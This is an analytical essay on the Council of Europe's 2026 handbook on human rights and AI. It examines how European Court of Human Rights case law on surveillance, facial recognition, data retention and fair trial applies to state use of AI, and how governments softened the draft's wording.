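# How the Council of Europe's AI handbook applies European Court of Human Rights case law

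## The handbook and its argument that the Convention already governs AI

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. It protects rights including life, liberty, fair trial, private life and free expression. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) decides complaints that a state has breached it. The Convention does not mention computers, but the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) (the handbook) explains what officials must do under the Convention when they buy or run artificial intelligence.

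The handbook comes from the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), a committee of government representatives. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, invited the CDDH to work on AI, and the CDDH assigned the work to a drafting group. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference for the CDDH Drafting Group on human rights* (2024) gave the group until 31 December 2025. The group met five times between September 2024 and October 2025, according to the project's web page, the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the last session lists officials from 14 governments among the attendees. Several of them, including the Spanish chairperson, Alfonso Brezmes, defend their states before the Court. Non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions also had seats. No judge of the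 Court is listed, so the handbook gives governments' reading of case law in which governments are the defendants.

The full CDDH reviewed the draft handbook paragraph by paragraph at its meeting of 24 to 27 November 2025, adopted it, and sent it to the Committee of Ministers "for information", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025). The handbook is not binding, and the CDDH did not ask the ministers to turn it into a recommendation to member states. Türkiye's representative expressed reservations about the concept of gender, but the CDDH left them out of the text "due to the nature of the Handbook".

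The handbook is written for government officials and policymakers who may know little about either human rights law or AI (§ 4). Part 2 explains technical concepts and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (§ 7). Part 3 sets out legal principles, and Part 4 applies them to eight public sectors: justice, law enforcement, immigration and border control, democratic processes, healthcare, social services, education, and employment. An outline from November 2024, the Council of Europe's *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2024), had seven sectors. It deferred democratic processes, housing, taxation and public administration, and only democratic processes later got a chapter. The CDDH's handbook also covers the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's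 treaty on social and economic rights, which 42 of the 46 states have joined in one version or another.

### The vocabulary, with a camera

Suppose a town puts a camera over the door of its public library and keeps the recordings. Filming visitors and storing the footage limits their right to private life, so it counts as an interference, meaning a state act that must be justified. Under the three-part test that the CDDH sets out in § 42 of the handbook, the camera must have a basis in law that people can find and whose effects they can foresee, serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and be necessary in a democratic society. It is necessary if it answers a pressing social need, is proportionate to the aim and uses the least restrictive means. Keeping the recordings for a week might pass the test, but ten years would be too long. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured,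 do not allow this balancing.

The Court leaves some of the town's choices alone because national authorities know local conditions better than an international court does. This latitude, called the margin of appreciation, is wider or narrower depending on the right and the circumstances (§ 33). A state can also have a positive obligation, which is a duty to act. If a neighbour points a camera at someone's bathroom window, for example, the state may have to provide a law and a court that can stop the neighbour, even though the town has done nothing. The Court also treats the Convention as a living instrument, which means it reads the text in the light of present-day conditions. This is how a 1950 right to respect for "correspondence" came to cover email.

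If the Court ruled on the library camera, its holding would be its decision on those facts. Any conclusion an official then drew about a camera that recognises faces would be an inference from that holding and might be wrong.

### The argument, premise by premise

The CDDH never sets out its case in one place. The parts lie scattered between §§ 3 and 34, and they differ in strength.

The first is the statement in § 3 that the Convention and the Social Charter "remain applicable in the context of AI", so that member states "must align" their frameworks on AI with them. The CDDH cites no judgment for this, but few lawyers would dispute it. States must secure the Convention rights to everyone within their jurisdiction (§ 32), and no article makes that duty depend on the tool a state uses. If a welfare office stops a family's benefit, the state is responsible whether a clerk or a program worked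 out the figure. This reasoning covers the state's own conduct, however, and harm from a private company's system comes under the Convention only through the state's positive obligations.

The next premise is that rights must be "practical and effective" (§ 31). The phrase comes from *Airey v. Ireland* (1979). Johanna Airey wanted a judicial separation, which only the High Court could grant. The procedure was complicated, and Ireland had no legal aid for civil cases. She could not pay a solicitor and found none willing to act. The Court held that Ireland had breached her right of access to a court and her right to respect for family life. It did not order Ireland to fund a lawyer in every civil case, and it mentioned a simpler procedure as another way to comply.

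From this the CDDH infers that states "should" safeguard people against AI-related harm, through measures that "may include" laws, resources and independent oversight bodies. At that level of generality the inference is sound. A person who may appeal against an automated refusal, but cannot find out what it rests on, is in something like Airey's position. But *Airey* leaves the means to the state, so an official who looks there for a list of required safeguards will come away without one. (The handbook's footnote 50 also cites § 24 of the judgment for the remark that no watertight division separates civil from social rights. The remark is in § 26.)

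The living instrument doctrine, in § 34, goes back to *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978). A juvenile court on the Isle of Man had sentenced a 15-year-old to three strokes of the birch for assault, and the police carried out the sentence. The Court held that this was degrading punishment. In its reasoning, it called the Convention a living instrument and said that commonly accepted standards in member states' penal policy had influenced it.

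That second half of the reasoning matters for AI because judges need some basis for deciding what present-day conditions require. In 1978 they could look at how other European states punished offenders. It is much less clear that 46 states share a standard for software that ranks benefit claims by risk of fraud. The CDDH allows for this in footnote 6, where it says that future outcomes will depend on the European standards "that will exist at the time". Some of those standards may come from the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's separate 2024 treaty on AI. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from Cambridge University Press, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation of human rights standards generally.

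The last premise is the Court's record with earlier technologies. In § 34 the CDDH cites judgments on bulk interception (*Big Brother Watch*), stored DNA and fingerprints (*S. and Marper*), facial recognition (*Glukhin*) and "the internet and digital tools". Of the two internet judgments, *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* is the more relevant. A Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, and the Court found a breach of freedom of expression. (The Court delivered the judgment on 18 December 2012, but the handbook gives the date it became final, 18 March 2013.) *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* was about police departments that refused to give an organisation the names of public defenders, and it mentions the internet only in passing. Even without that case, the record makes it very hard to argue that a technology falls outside the Convention because it is new.

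The CDDH concedes in § 30 that there is "as yet only limited guidance" from the Court on AI, and in footnote 49 that the Court "has yet to directly address AI", although it has examined technologies "integrating AI features", such as facial recognition. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions had objected to an earlier, less qualified version of this statement. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), dated February, it wrote that *Glukhin* had already dealt with AI's impact on the Convention. The objection is reasonable, because § 17 of the handbook lists recognition, meaning the identification and categorisation of images and video, among the outputs of AI systems, so facial recognition is AI by the CDDH's own account. The footnote's claim therefore depends on the word "directly". It describes the case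 law as it stood when the handbook came out in April 2026, and a later judgment on an AI system could make it out of date.

An official cannot tell from this who would win a given case, and in § 4 the CDDH disclaims any prediction of "specific outcomes". When it writes in § 34 that the Court is "expected" to apply the Convention to AI, it predicts only that such cases will fall under the Convention.

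### Whether the Convention is enough

Existing law can apply to AI but do little to regulate it. The Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) addressed this problem in a feasibility study of December 2020. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, a primer on the study by The Alan Turing Institute and the Council of Europe, describes the study's aim as an international legal response that "fills existing gaps in legislation", with binding and non-binding instruments fitted to the risks. CAHAI proposed nine principles and priorities that states could write into law. Such laws could specify what the right to private life does not, such as which logs a ministry must keep or when it must test a system for bias.

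The Court's procedure adds to the case for new law, because an agency could replace the system in dispute more than once before the Court rules. Applicants must first exhaust the remedies in their own country (§ 24) and then wait for the Court's judgment. Going by the year at the end of each application number in the handbook's citations, that wait was about three years for *Glukhin*, four for *S. and Marper* and eight for *Big Brother Watch*.

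Applicants must also claim to be victims of a violation, which is difficult for some kinds of harm. For example, a system might slightly lower the chances of everyone in a postcode, and the people who lose out may never learn that they have a complaint. The CDDH warns in § 48 that postcodes and spending habits can stand in for ethnicity or gender and make discrimination hard to trace. University Women of Europe raised this problem in the February comments, asking how far a remedy is even conceivable when those affected cannot understand the subject. The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, called the first draft "generally inconclusive" and asked how "justiciable" the rights were. Later drafts resolved some of its criticism by giving law enforcement, migration and education their own chapters, but adding chapters could not as easily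 answer the question about justiciability.

Defenders of the existing law reply that national courts and ministries apply the Convention long before Strasbourg does, and the United Kingdom pointed out in its comments that its own courts do so routinely. Positive obligations can also take effect before anyone complains, since under § 38 they may require a state to assess the risks of an AI system. CAHAI based its proposals on existing human rights, so its study supports the claim that these rights apply, though CAHAI denied that they are enough.

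The first two answers partly meet the complaint about delay. They do less for people who do not know that a system has harmed them, because a duty to prevent harm is weak when nobody can enforce it. On balance, the CDDH has a very strong case that the Convention applies to AI. It does not claim that the Convention is sufficient, and the case for that is poor. The handbook could still hinder new law. When the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a recommendation to guide states on AI in migration management, the CDDH replied in published comments by recalling the handbook it was preparing.

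### What the Framework Convention leaves out

The Framework Convention, the new law that followed, has gaps of its own, which the CDDH describes in § 26 of the handbook. It exempts national defence entirely. It also exempts activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that states conduct them consistently with international law, including human rights law. Research and development is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For companies that act independently of the state, each party may either apply the treaty's own rules or take "other appropriate measures".

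The Convention has no matching exemptions. It treats national security as a legitimate aim for restricting certain rights, such as the right to private life, so a state that relies on it must still show that the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary. The Convention has no general exception for defence either, although states may suspend many of the rights in war or another public emergency. The Conference of INGOs wanted the handbook to deal with national security because the EU's AI Act also leaves the subject out, whereas the Convention covers it.

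The Framework Convention also binds only the states that join it. It has been open for signature since 5 September 2024, according to ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA*, a notice about the Council of Europe's risk-assessment method for AI. Signature alone does not make a state a party. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Footnote 3 of the handbook refers readers to the Council of Europe's treaty register for the current count. A member state that never ratifies the Framework Convention still owes everyone within its jurisdiction the rights in the Convention, as the CDDH points out in § 3.

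### What governments asked to change

Governments commented on the first draft in February 2025 and on a fuller draft in March. The March comments are in a second compilation, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025). The United Kingdom was the most active on the introduction and the general principles, and most of its requests had a similar aim.

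| Final paragraph | First draft | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 3 | Convention and Charter "remain fully applicable" | United Kingdom: "remain relevant" | "remain applicable" |
| § 4 | Standards "apply" to AI activities | United Kingdom: "may apply" | "may apply" |
| § 26 | Three exemptions, listed alike | Czechia and Türkiye: show that they differ | Defence exempt outright, the others with conditions |
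| § 31 | Effective rights involve "not only adopting legislation" | United Kingdom: legislation is not always necessary | "may involve adopting legislation" |
| § 37 | State may have to "impose sanctions" | United Kingdom: the duty is to have mechanisms for sanctions | "adequate and effective mechanisms under which sanctions may be imposed" |

Other requests were more technical. Germany wanted a short explanation of negative, positive and procedural obligations, which is now in § 35. It also wanted "high-risk" removed from the account of the Framework Convention, because the term belongs to the EU's AI Act and many negotiating states outside the EU rejected that categorisation. The term no longer appears in § 28. Switzerland, which has not joined the Social Charter, asked the drafters to make clear that not every member state has joined, and this is now clear in § 25 and its footnote.

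The drafters did not adopt some requests. Czechia suggested discussing the "essence" of a right, the Court's idea that a restriction must not destroy the core of the right it restricts, but the general principles in §§ 31 to 43 include no such discussion. The United Kingdom asked the drafters to say that the handbook is a guide and not the only way to encourage compliance, which the introduction does not do. In March, the United Kingdom also asked for "existing obligations" in § 3, to show that the text creates no new ones, but the final version uses only "obligations".

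The drafters weakened the text most on risk assessment. In the first draft, positive obligations "require" states to assess proactively whether AI systems might harm human rights. In § 38, they "may require" this, and only "where necessary". No government in these comments denied that the Convention applies to AI, though the British use of "relevant" came closest to doing so. The drafters softened the account of what the Convention then requires a state to do.

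The wording kept softening until publication. The Council of Europe's *[DRAFT] Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), which the drafting group sent up on 3 November 2025, refers in § 30 to "limited jurisprudence" from the Court and to established principles that "offer guidance" on how the Convention may apply to AI. The published version says that the Court has given "limited guidance" and that the principles "can inform" how the Convention may apply.

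## Surveillance, facial recognition and stored data

The Council of Europe's handbook is less cautious about the case law in its chapter on policing than elsewhere. In § 112, the CDDH writes that the Court's jurisprudence "highlights the risks" that broad use of AI systems in law enforcement poses to private life, free expression and assembly. This is hard to reconcile with footnote 49, which concedes that the Court has yet to address AI directly. Of the judgments cited from § 112 to § 123, only *Glukhin v. Russia* concerned a system of this kind. The others, on matters such as phone taps, security files and a camera in a prison, establish the risks of surveillance. The CDDH itself infers that AI makes those risks worse by increasing the "scope, speed, and scale" of surveillance (§ 115). The inference is plausible, but how well the older cases support it depends on what the Court objected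 to in them.

The CDDH starts from Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The article covers the collection and processing of personal data and the interception of emails and phone calls (§ 49), so a state must justify both under the three-part test. In §§ 52 and 53 the CDDH says that AI systems take in large volumes of personal data and infer sensitive facts from it, sometimes without the person's knowledge, and that opaque models make it hard to find out how the data has been used. The CDDH cites no judgment for these two paragraphs.

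### Collecting, storing and analysing

A police camera system can film people, keep the footage and run software on it. The CDDH mostly treats these as one activity, "collection and processing", but the Court has not treated them all the same way.

Watching a public place through a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life, but making a systematic or permanent record can. Other kinds of data collection in public do interfere, such as tracking someone's car with a GPS device.

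The case law is clearest on storage. When a public authority stores data about someone's private life, that is an interference whether or not anyone uses the data.

Analysis matters most for AI, but the law on it is less settled. The Court came closest to treating it separately in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the mass interception of internet traffic. It divided the process into stages: intercepting and initially keeping the data, searching it automatically, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing the product. The Court said that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the interference grows more serious as the process goes on. In *Glukhin*, by contrast, it found a single interference covering everything the police did with the applicant's data, including facial recognition.

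Suppose a transport authority lawfully keeps thirty days of footage and then buys software that can search it for faces. The stages in *Big Brother Watch* suggest that the searches need their own justification, even though the authority films nobody new and stores nothing for longer, but the Court has not squarely held this for images. The position is clearer if the storage itself was unlawful. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the Court held that a law making telecoms companies keep everyone's communications data breached Article 8, and that the authorities' later access to and use of the data therefore did too.

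### Fingerprints, photographs and an activist's file

The main authority on storage is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). In 2001 English police took fingerprints and DNA samples from S., an 11-year-old charged with attempted robbery, and Michael Marper, who was charged with harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after he and his partner reconciled. The police refused to destroy the material because the law let them keep it indefinitely. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, sided with the police. The judge who gave the leading judgment doubted that retention was an interference at all and called any interference "very modest indeed".

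The Court held that the retention breached Article 8. It was "struck by the blanket and indiscriminate nature" of the power, which applied to suspects of any age and to minor offences, with no time limit and no independent review. The database held about 181,000 profiles that the police would previously have had to destroy on request. Of these, 8,251 had matched traces from crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders. The Court accepted that the larger database had helped to detect crime, but the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions or had depended on keeping the data indefinitely. In most of the government's examples, a suspect's DNA had matched a trace from an earlier crime, which the police could have discovered without keeping the profile afterwards. The same questions would apply to a face-matching database defended by its number of matches.

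The United Kingdom also argued that comparisons with other states meant little because it was ahead of them in using DNA. The Court replied that a state that claims to lead in a new technology "bears special responsibility" for weighing the benefits against private life. The CDDH reasonably repeats this in § 33 as a general principle for new technologies, but the remark did not decide the case by itself. Most other states with DNA databases required deletion after an acquittal, and that consensus narrowed the British margin of appreciation. If European states have no common practice on live facial recognition, the first state whose police adopt it might bear the special responsibility and still have a wider margin. The Court has not said how the two would combine.

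The European Court of Human Rights later considered photographs in the *Case of Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020). Police in Northern Ireland had arrested Fergus Gaughran for drink-driving, and a court fined him £50 and banned him from driving for a year. The police intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and custody photograph indefinitely. When the UK Supreme Court rejected his case in 2015, it noted that the photograph was held on a standalone database that could not match faces. The European Court asked the UK government whether this was still true. The government answered that the police could upload photographs from the local database to a national one that had facial recognition software.

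That answer affected the Court's reasoning on two points. The Court had "no doubt" that taking and keeping the photograph was an interference, because the police might apply facial recognition to it, and it did not ask whether they ever had. It also declined to defer to the Supreme Court's assessment, partly because the technology had advanced since then. It found a breach of Article 8 because the regime applied regardless of the seriousness of the offence and offered no real review. This is probably the most useful of the older cases for an official, because a legal opinion that clears a photo archive today may no longer hold once someone connects the archive to new software.

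*Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) concerned John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no convictions, whose presence at demonstrations police had recorded in a database on "domestic extremism". The Court accepted that police had reason to collect the information, because some of the protests had involved disorder, but it held that keeping it breached Article 8. The entries revealed his political opinions, which call for heightened protection, and no rule set a maximum period for keeping them. The Court also rejected the argument that deletion would be too much work, because a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as a justification. This reasoning could cause trouble for AI developers in government, since removing one person's data from a trained model is far harder than deleting a file, although the CDDH does not draw this analogy.

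Oddly, the CDDH cites *Gaughran* and *Catt* in its chapter on immigration and border control but not in its chapter on policing. Footnote 243 cites § 68 of *Gaughran*, which summarises a Home Office report, but the finding on photographs is in § 70. In § 134 the CDDH warns that blanket retention of biometric data "may pose a specific risk" when combined with AI, and cites *S. and Marper*. The argument against blanket retention is arguably stronger for migrants than for S. and Marper, who had at least been suspects, but the Court stressed that it was ruling only on people in the applicants' position.

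The wording is firmer in § 136, where AI systems for screening travellers "must" have safeguards such as time limits and a real chance of having data deleted. This requirement rests on judgments about ordinary police databases, such as *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), in which the police had registered a human rights activist in a system that tracked his journeys by train and air. The advice in § 135 that a person should check each automated match comes instead from an opinion of the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

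### Interception: six safeguards or eight

The CDDH draws on a long series of judgments about phone taps in its discussion of secret surveillance. It states in § 116 that such powers are allowed only as far as "strictly necessary" to safeguard democratic institutions, citing *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016). Two members of a Hungarian watchdog organisation had challenged a law that let an anti-terrorism unit spy on people with a minister's approval but not a judge's. The Court found a breach. It also held that the surveillance must be strictly necessary to obtain vital intelligence in the individual operation, a requirement the CDDH does not mention.

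The requirement in § 118 that a non-judicial supervisor be independent of the agency doing the surveillance comes from *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian law required phone companies to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. Zakharov, a publisher, could not prove that anyone had listened to his. The Court let him challenge the law anyway, because the surveillance was secret and Russia offered no effective way to contest it. This partly solves the problem of people who never learn that a system has affected them, at least where the system is secret.

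The CDDH then lists six minimum safeguards for interception "in the course of criminal investigations" (§ 118). They come from § 335 of *Big Brother Watch*, and the CDDH labels them correctly. But the case itself was about bulk interception. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, journalists and campaign groups complained that British intelligence was collecting traffic from internet cables in bulk and searching it automatically. The Court wrote a separate list for that kind of operation in § 361.

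| Criminal investigations (§ 335) | Bulk interception (§ 361) |
|---|---|
| Offences that can justify interception | Grounds for authorising bulk interception |
| Categories of people liable to interception | Circumstances in which authorities may intercept an individual's communications |
| No separate item | Procedure for granting authorisation |
| Procedure for examining, using and storing data | Procedures for selecting, examining and using material |
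| Precautions when sharing data | Precautions when sharing material |
| Time limit on interception; rules on erasure (two items) | Limits on duration and storage; rules on erasure (one item) |
| No separate item | Supervision by an independent authority with power to act on breaches |
| No separate item | Independent review afterwards, with power to act on breaches |

The list of safeguards for criminal investigations is designed for cases with a suspect and an offence. A program that searches millions of messages for suspicious patterns starts with neither, and the Court said that the first two safeguards do not readily apply to bulk interception. The CDDH mentions bulk interception in § 115, but three paragraphs later it gives officials the list made for criminal investigations.

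As a result, the handbook's main omission is the selection step. In *Big Brother Watch* the Court found a breach partly because no independent body authorised the interception, and partly because of weak control over selectors, the search terms that decide whose messages an analyst sees. In an AI system, the model and its settings serve this function. An official who had read § 361 would ask who approved them and who checks them while the system runs. The CDDH does recommend supervision in § 118, preferably by a judge, but that section does not address how a system selects people.

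The longer list might also have appealed to governments, because in *Big Brother Watch* the Court did not condemn bulk interception as such and left states a wide margin in deciding whether they need it for national security. An agency could cite the case in favour of an AI system that searches mass data, provided that safeguards apply from start to finish. It is doubtful that the Court would be as tolerant of such searches in ordinary policing, since the case mainly concerned foreign intelligence.

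In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), which the CDDH cites only in a footnote, a Telegram user challenged rules that required messaging services to store all users' messages for six months and help the security service decrypt them. The Court treated the compulsory storage as an interference even though a private company stored the messages. It found a breach, in part because decrypting a few suspects' messages would have required weakening encryption for everyone.

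### The man with the cardboard figure

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police who were monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel. The posts did not name him, but the police identified him in under two days. They collected footage from station cameras and arrested him in the underground a week after the protest. Russian law let people demonstrate alone without giving notice unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A court decided that the cardboard figure was one because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

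Glukhin said the police had told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him, but he had no document to prove it. Russian law did not require the police to record or disclose their use of the technology. When the Court asked the Russian government about the allegation, the government neither denied it nor offered another explanation. To defend the legality of the police's actions, the government relied on a decree about cameras that identify people in the underground, which the Court took as an implicit admission. The Court also noted public reports of many similar cases. It therefore accepted "in the particular circumstances of the case" that the police had used facial recognition, first to identify Glukhin and then to find him.

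The judges unanimously found two violations. The protester's arrest and conviction breached his freedom of expression under Article 10, because the protest was peaceful and the authorities' only reason for acting was that he had not notified them. The use of facial recognition breached Article 8. It was "particularly intrusive", the data revealed his political opinions, and the offence was minor, so it met no pressing social need. The Court added that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that using the technology against peaceful protesters could deter others from speaking or assembling.

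In Glukhin, the Court had "strong doubts" that Russian law was precise enough, but did not rule on the point. It declined to say whether facial recognition can be justified in general (§ 85), and it considered the protest under Article 10, so it made no separate finding on freedom of assembly. The CDDH's footnote 227 cites § 85 for the statement that identifying peaceful demonstrators with facial recognition may violate the Convention, but the support for that is in §§ 88 to 90. The CDDH also leaves out how Glukhin proved his case, which matters in practice because judges may believe the applicant if the police keep no log of their use of facial recognition.

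Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, describe *Glukhin* as the Court's first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. How much the judgment prohibits is open to interpretation. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads it to mean that blanket use of facial recognition to identify protesters would violate their rights unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards exist. The CDDH takes much the same view in § 123, recommending clear rules, independent scrutiny and effective remedies.

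But the Court went further in § 90. It called the use of the technology against someone exercising free expression "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society", and it did not say that better rules would make such use acceptable. Russia lost because the measure was unnecessary, and a more detailed statute would not have changed that. The stricter reading is the better one in cases involving peaceful protesters accused of a minor offence. Cocito's reading fits the cases that the Court left open, such as a search for someone wanted for murder.

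### Live facial recognition at a demonstration

Suppose police park a van with a camera beside a peaceful march against rent increases. Software compares every passing face with a watchlist of 500 people and, within a second, deletes those that do not match. Officers stop anyone who matches.

In *Glukhin*, the Court held that there is an interference when the software identifies a marcher and the police arrest them. For everyone else, the answer rests on analogy. In an older decision, *Friedl v. Austria*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine cases before the Court did, found no interference in keeping anonymous photographs of demonstrators. However, as the Court recalled in *S. and Marper*, the Commission gave special weight to the authorities not having tried to identify anyone by data processing. With the van, the police try to identify everyone, so the Court would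 probably find an interference here too, though a brief one.

The police then need a basis in law. In *Glukhin*, the Court reasoned that facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, but it decided the case on necessity. It did the same in *S. and Marper* and *Gaughran* after raising concerns about the quality of the law. The holdings that surveillance law was too weak come from interception cases such as *Roman Zakharov*, so applying them to facial recognition relies on an analogy, though a strong one. A British court has already applied similar reasoning to facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned live facial recognition at a protest outside an arms fair, among other places, the Court of Appeal held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

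The police can easily identify a legitimate aim by citing the prevention of crime, and in *Glukhin* the Court simply assumed one.

Necessity depends on who is on the watchlist. If it contains people whose only offence was failing to notify the authorities of an earlier protest, the holding in *Glukhin* applies almost directly and the police lose. If it contains people wanted for serious violence, no holding settles the matter. The Court has accepted that fighting serious crime depends heavily on modern methods of identification, and the gravity of the offence counts in the state's favour. But the police would have to meet the highest level of justification, because they would be scanning hundreds of people who are exercising a Convention right, and explain why they could not look for the suspects elsewhere. A 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which the Court quoted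 at length in *Glukhin*, would allow recording at an assembly only where there are concrete signs of serious crime, and noted doubts that facial recognition at peaceful protests could ever be proportionate. The Court did not adopt that position, but it has not rejected it either, so the marchers' lawyers can still argue for it.

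## Automated decisions and the right to challenge them

The European Convention on Human Rights has no article on automated decisions, so the Council of Europe's handbook derives protection from four of its general guarantees: fair trial (Article 6), liberty (Article 5), an effective remedy (Article 13) and non-discrimination (Article 14). EU data protection law does regulate automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer turned down by a phone company after an automated credit check could demand an explanation of how the system had used the customer's data. The updated version of Convention 108 contains a right to human oversight, but it is not yet in force.

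Article 6 applies when someone faces a criminal charge or a dispute over "civil rights and obligations" (§ 94). It mainly governs the court hearing and places few requirements on the administrative decision before it. An agency may let a program decide, provided that the person affected can then take the dispute to an independent court that examines it properly. The Court has long treated most disputes over welfare benefits as civil, but not decisions on the entry, residence or removal of foreigners (§ 139). Article 6 therefore usually gives people the right to go to court when a program stops their benefit, but not when it refuses them a visa.

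Article 13 fills part of that gap. It requires a remedy only for people with an arguable complaint under another Convention right, and the remedy need not always come from a judge (§ 54). An asylum seeker who faces removal to a country that tortures people has such a complaint. The CDDH infers from judgments on such removals that border authorities using AI must be transparent enough for people to contest the outcome (§ 139). But the Convention gives nobody a right to enter a country (§ 129), so Article 13 will usually not apply to a tourist refused a visa because of a risk score.

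The immigration chapter leaves out a helpful case, *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020). Romania expelled two Pakistani students based on classified information that neither they nor their lawyers could see. The Court found a breach of Article 1 of Protocol No. 7, which protects lawfully resident foreigners against expulsion without proper procedure, because the students had learned almost nothing about the allegations and no other safeguard made up for that lack of information. A resident facing expulsion because of a secret score could make the same argument.

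The other two articles, 5 and 14, are narrower. Article 5 covers only deprivation of liberty, and Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. Protocol No. 12 contains a general prohibition of discrimination, but only 20 states have ratified it (footnote 84).

On one point, access to a court, the CDDH can cite a ruling about software. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), a lawyer filed an action on paper because the courts' electronic platform had no suitable form for it, and the Court of Cassation ruled that he should have used the platform anyway. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was excessively formalistic and breached the right of access to a court. The CDDH concludes in § 103 that technical hurdles in an AI system should not keep people out of court either. This inference is safe because the Court's reasoning did not depend on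 the type of software.

### The prosecutor's search engine

The CDDH relies on the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) when it discusses evidence sorted by software. (Footnote 181 dates the judgment 4 September 2019, when it became final, but the Court delivered it on 4 June.) Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks, collapsed in October 2008. Weeks earlier it had announced that a company owned by a member of Qatar's royal family had bought 5.01% of its shares. Kaupþing had lent the whole purchase price. Icelandic courts convicted three of the bank's senior figures and a major shareholder of market manipulation. They also convicted the three bankers of breach of trust. The sentences ranged from four to five and a half years.

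The prosecutor had seized data that included an estimated 20 million emails. To search it, investigators typed keywords into Clearwell, an "e-discovery" program for finding documents in large collections. Three searches produced folders holding about 776,000 documents. The investigators narrowed these down by searching further and reading them, and marked the relevant ones as "investigation documents". The prosecution submitted some 6,300 pages to the trial court.

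The defence received the evidence submitted to the court and could see the investigation documents, but it could not search the other material the police had gathered. In March 2013 the defendants asked for a summary of everything the police had gathered and not submitted or, failing that, of the Clearwell folders, or at least of the documents in them that matched 15 search terms. The trial court refused because the law did not oblige the prosecution to create new documents. In Strasbourg the defendants argued that only the prosecution could search the data. They pointed to another case from the financial crisis, in which the defence had disproved a claim about an unsecured loan once it could search certain emails. The government replied that the data was full of other people's private information, and that letting the defence search it would amount to giving the defence police powers.

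The Court found that the prosecution had no advantage over the defence with the full mass of data, because it did not know what the data contained either. But investigators had worked through the Clearwell folders, so the Court said that the defence should in principle be able to have further searches run on them. Refusing this would raise an issue under Article 6 § 3(b), the right to adequate facilities for preparing a defence. The Court also called the defence's involvement in setting the search criteria an important safeguard. It still found no violation, because the defendants had never formally asked a court for access to the full collection or for further searches.

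That last step is hard to reconcile with the March 2013 request. The Icelandic courts had treated it as a request for a new document rather than for access, but a list of documents matching 15 search terms is close to what a fresh search would have produced. Judge Darian Pavli dissented on this point and would have found a violation. The Court found a breach of Article 6 only on a ground unrelated to the software, which was that a Supreme Court judge's son had headed the bank's legal department while the bank was suing two of the defendants.

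In § 100, the CDDH says that a party should "in every case" be aware of an AI system's role in the proceedings, its criteria and its possible effect on the outcome, but it cites nothing for this. It cites *Sigurður Einarsson* for the next sentence, which says that concerns may arise when a party cannot properly scrutinise "AI-analysed data used as evidence". The case supports neither sentence well. The defendants knew about the Clearwell search software, and they complained about material that the prosecution had not used as evidence. Clearwell, as the judgment describes it, was also not AI in the handbook's sense. It returned documents containing the words that investigators had typed in, and § 8 excludes software that merely follows rules written by people. In footnote 181, the CDDH nevertheless describes Judge Pavli's opinion as "focusing on questions of the use of AI systems".

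The case supports a more modest claim, that when investigators use software to sift material, the defence should have a chance to influence the sifting and should explicitly ask a judge for it. § 100 also says that a defendant will probably need to be able to challenge a system's scientific validity and biases. That is a reasonable inference from the general right to contest evidence, but no court in this case decided it.

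### Two cases about a messaging app

After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities detained and prosecuted thousands of people for using ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. They said only followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom they blamed for the coup, had used it. *Akgün v. Turkey* (2021) concerned a former police officer whom a Turkish court had detained on the basis of a document identifying him as a ByLock user. The document did not indicate how the authorities had reached this conclusion or what data they had used. The European Court of Human Rights held that the document alone could not create the reasonable suspicion that Article 5 requires for detention. It also found a breach because he had been unable to challenge the document effectively.

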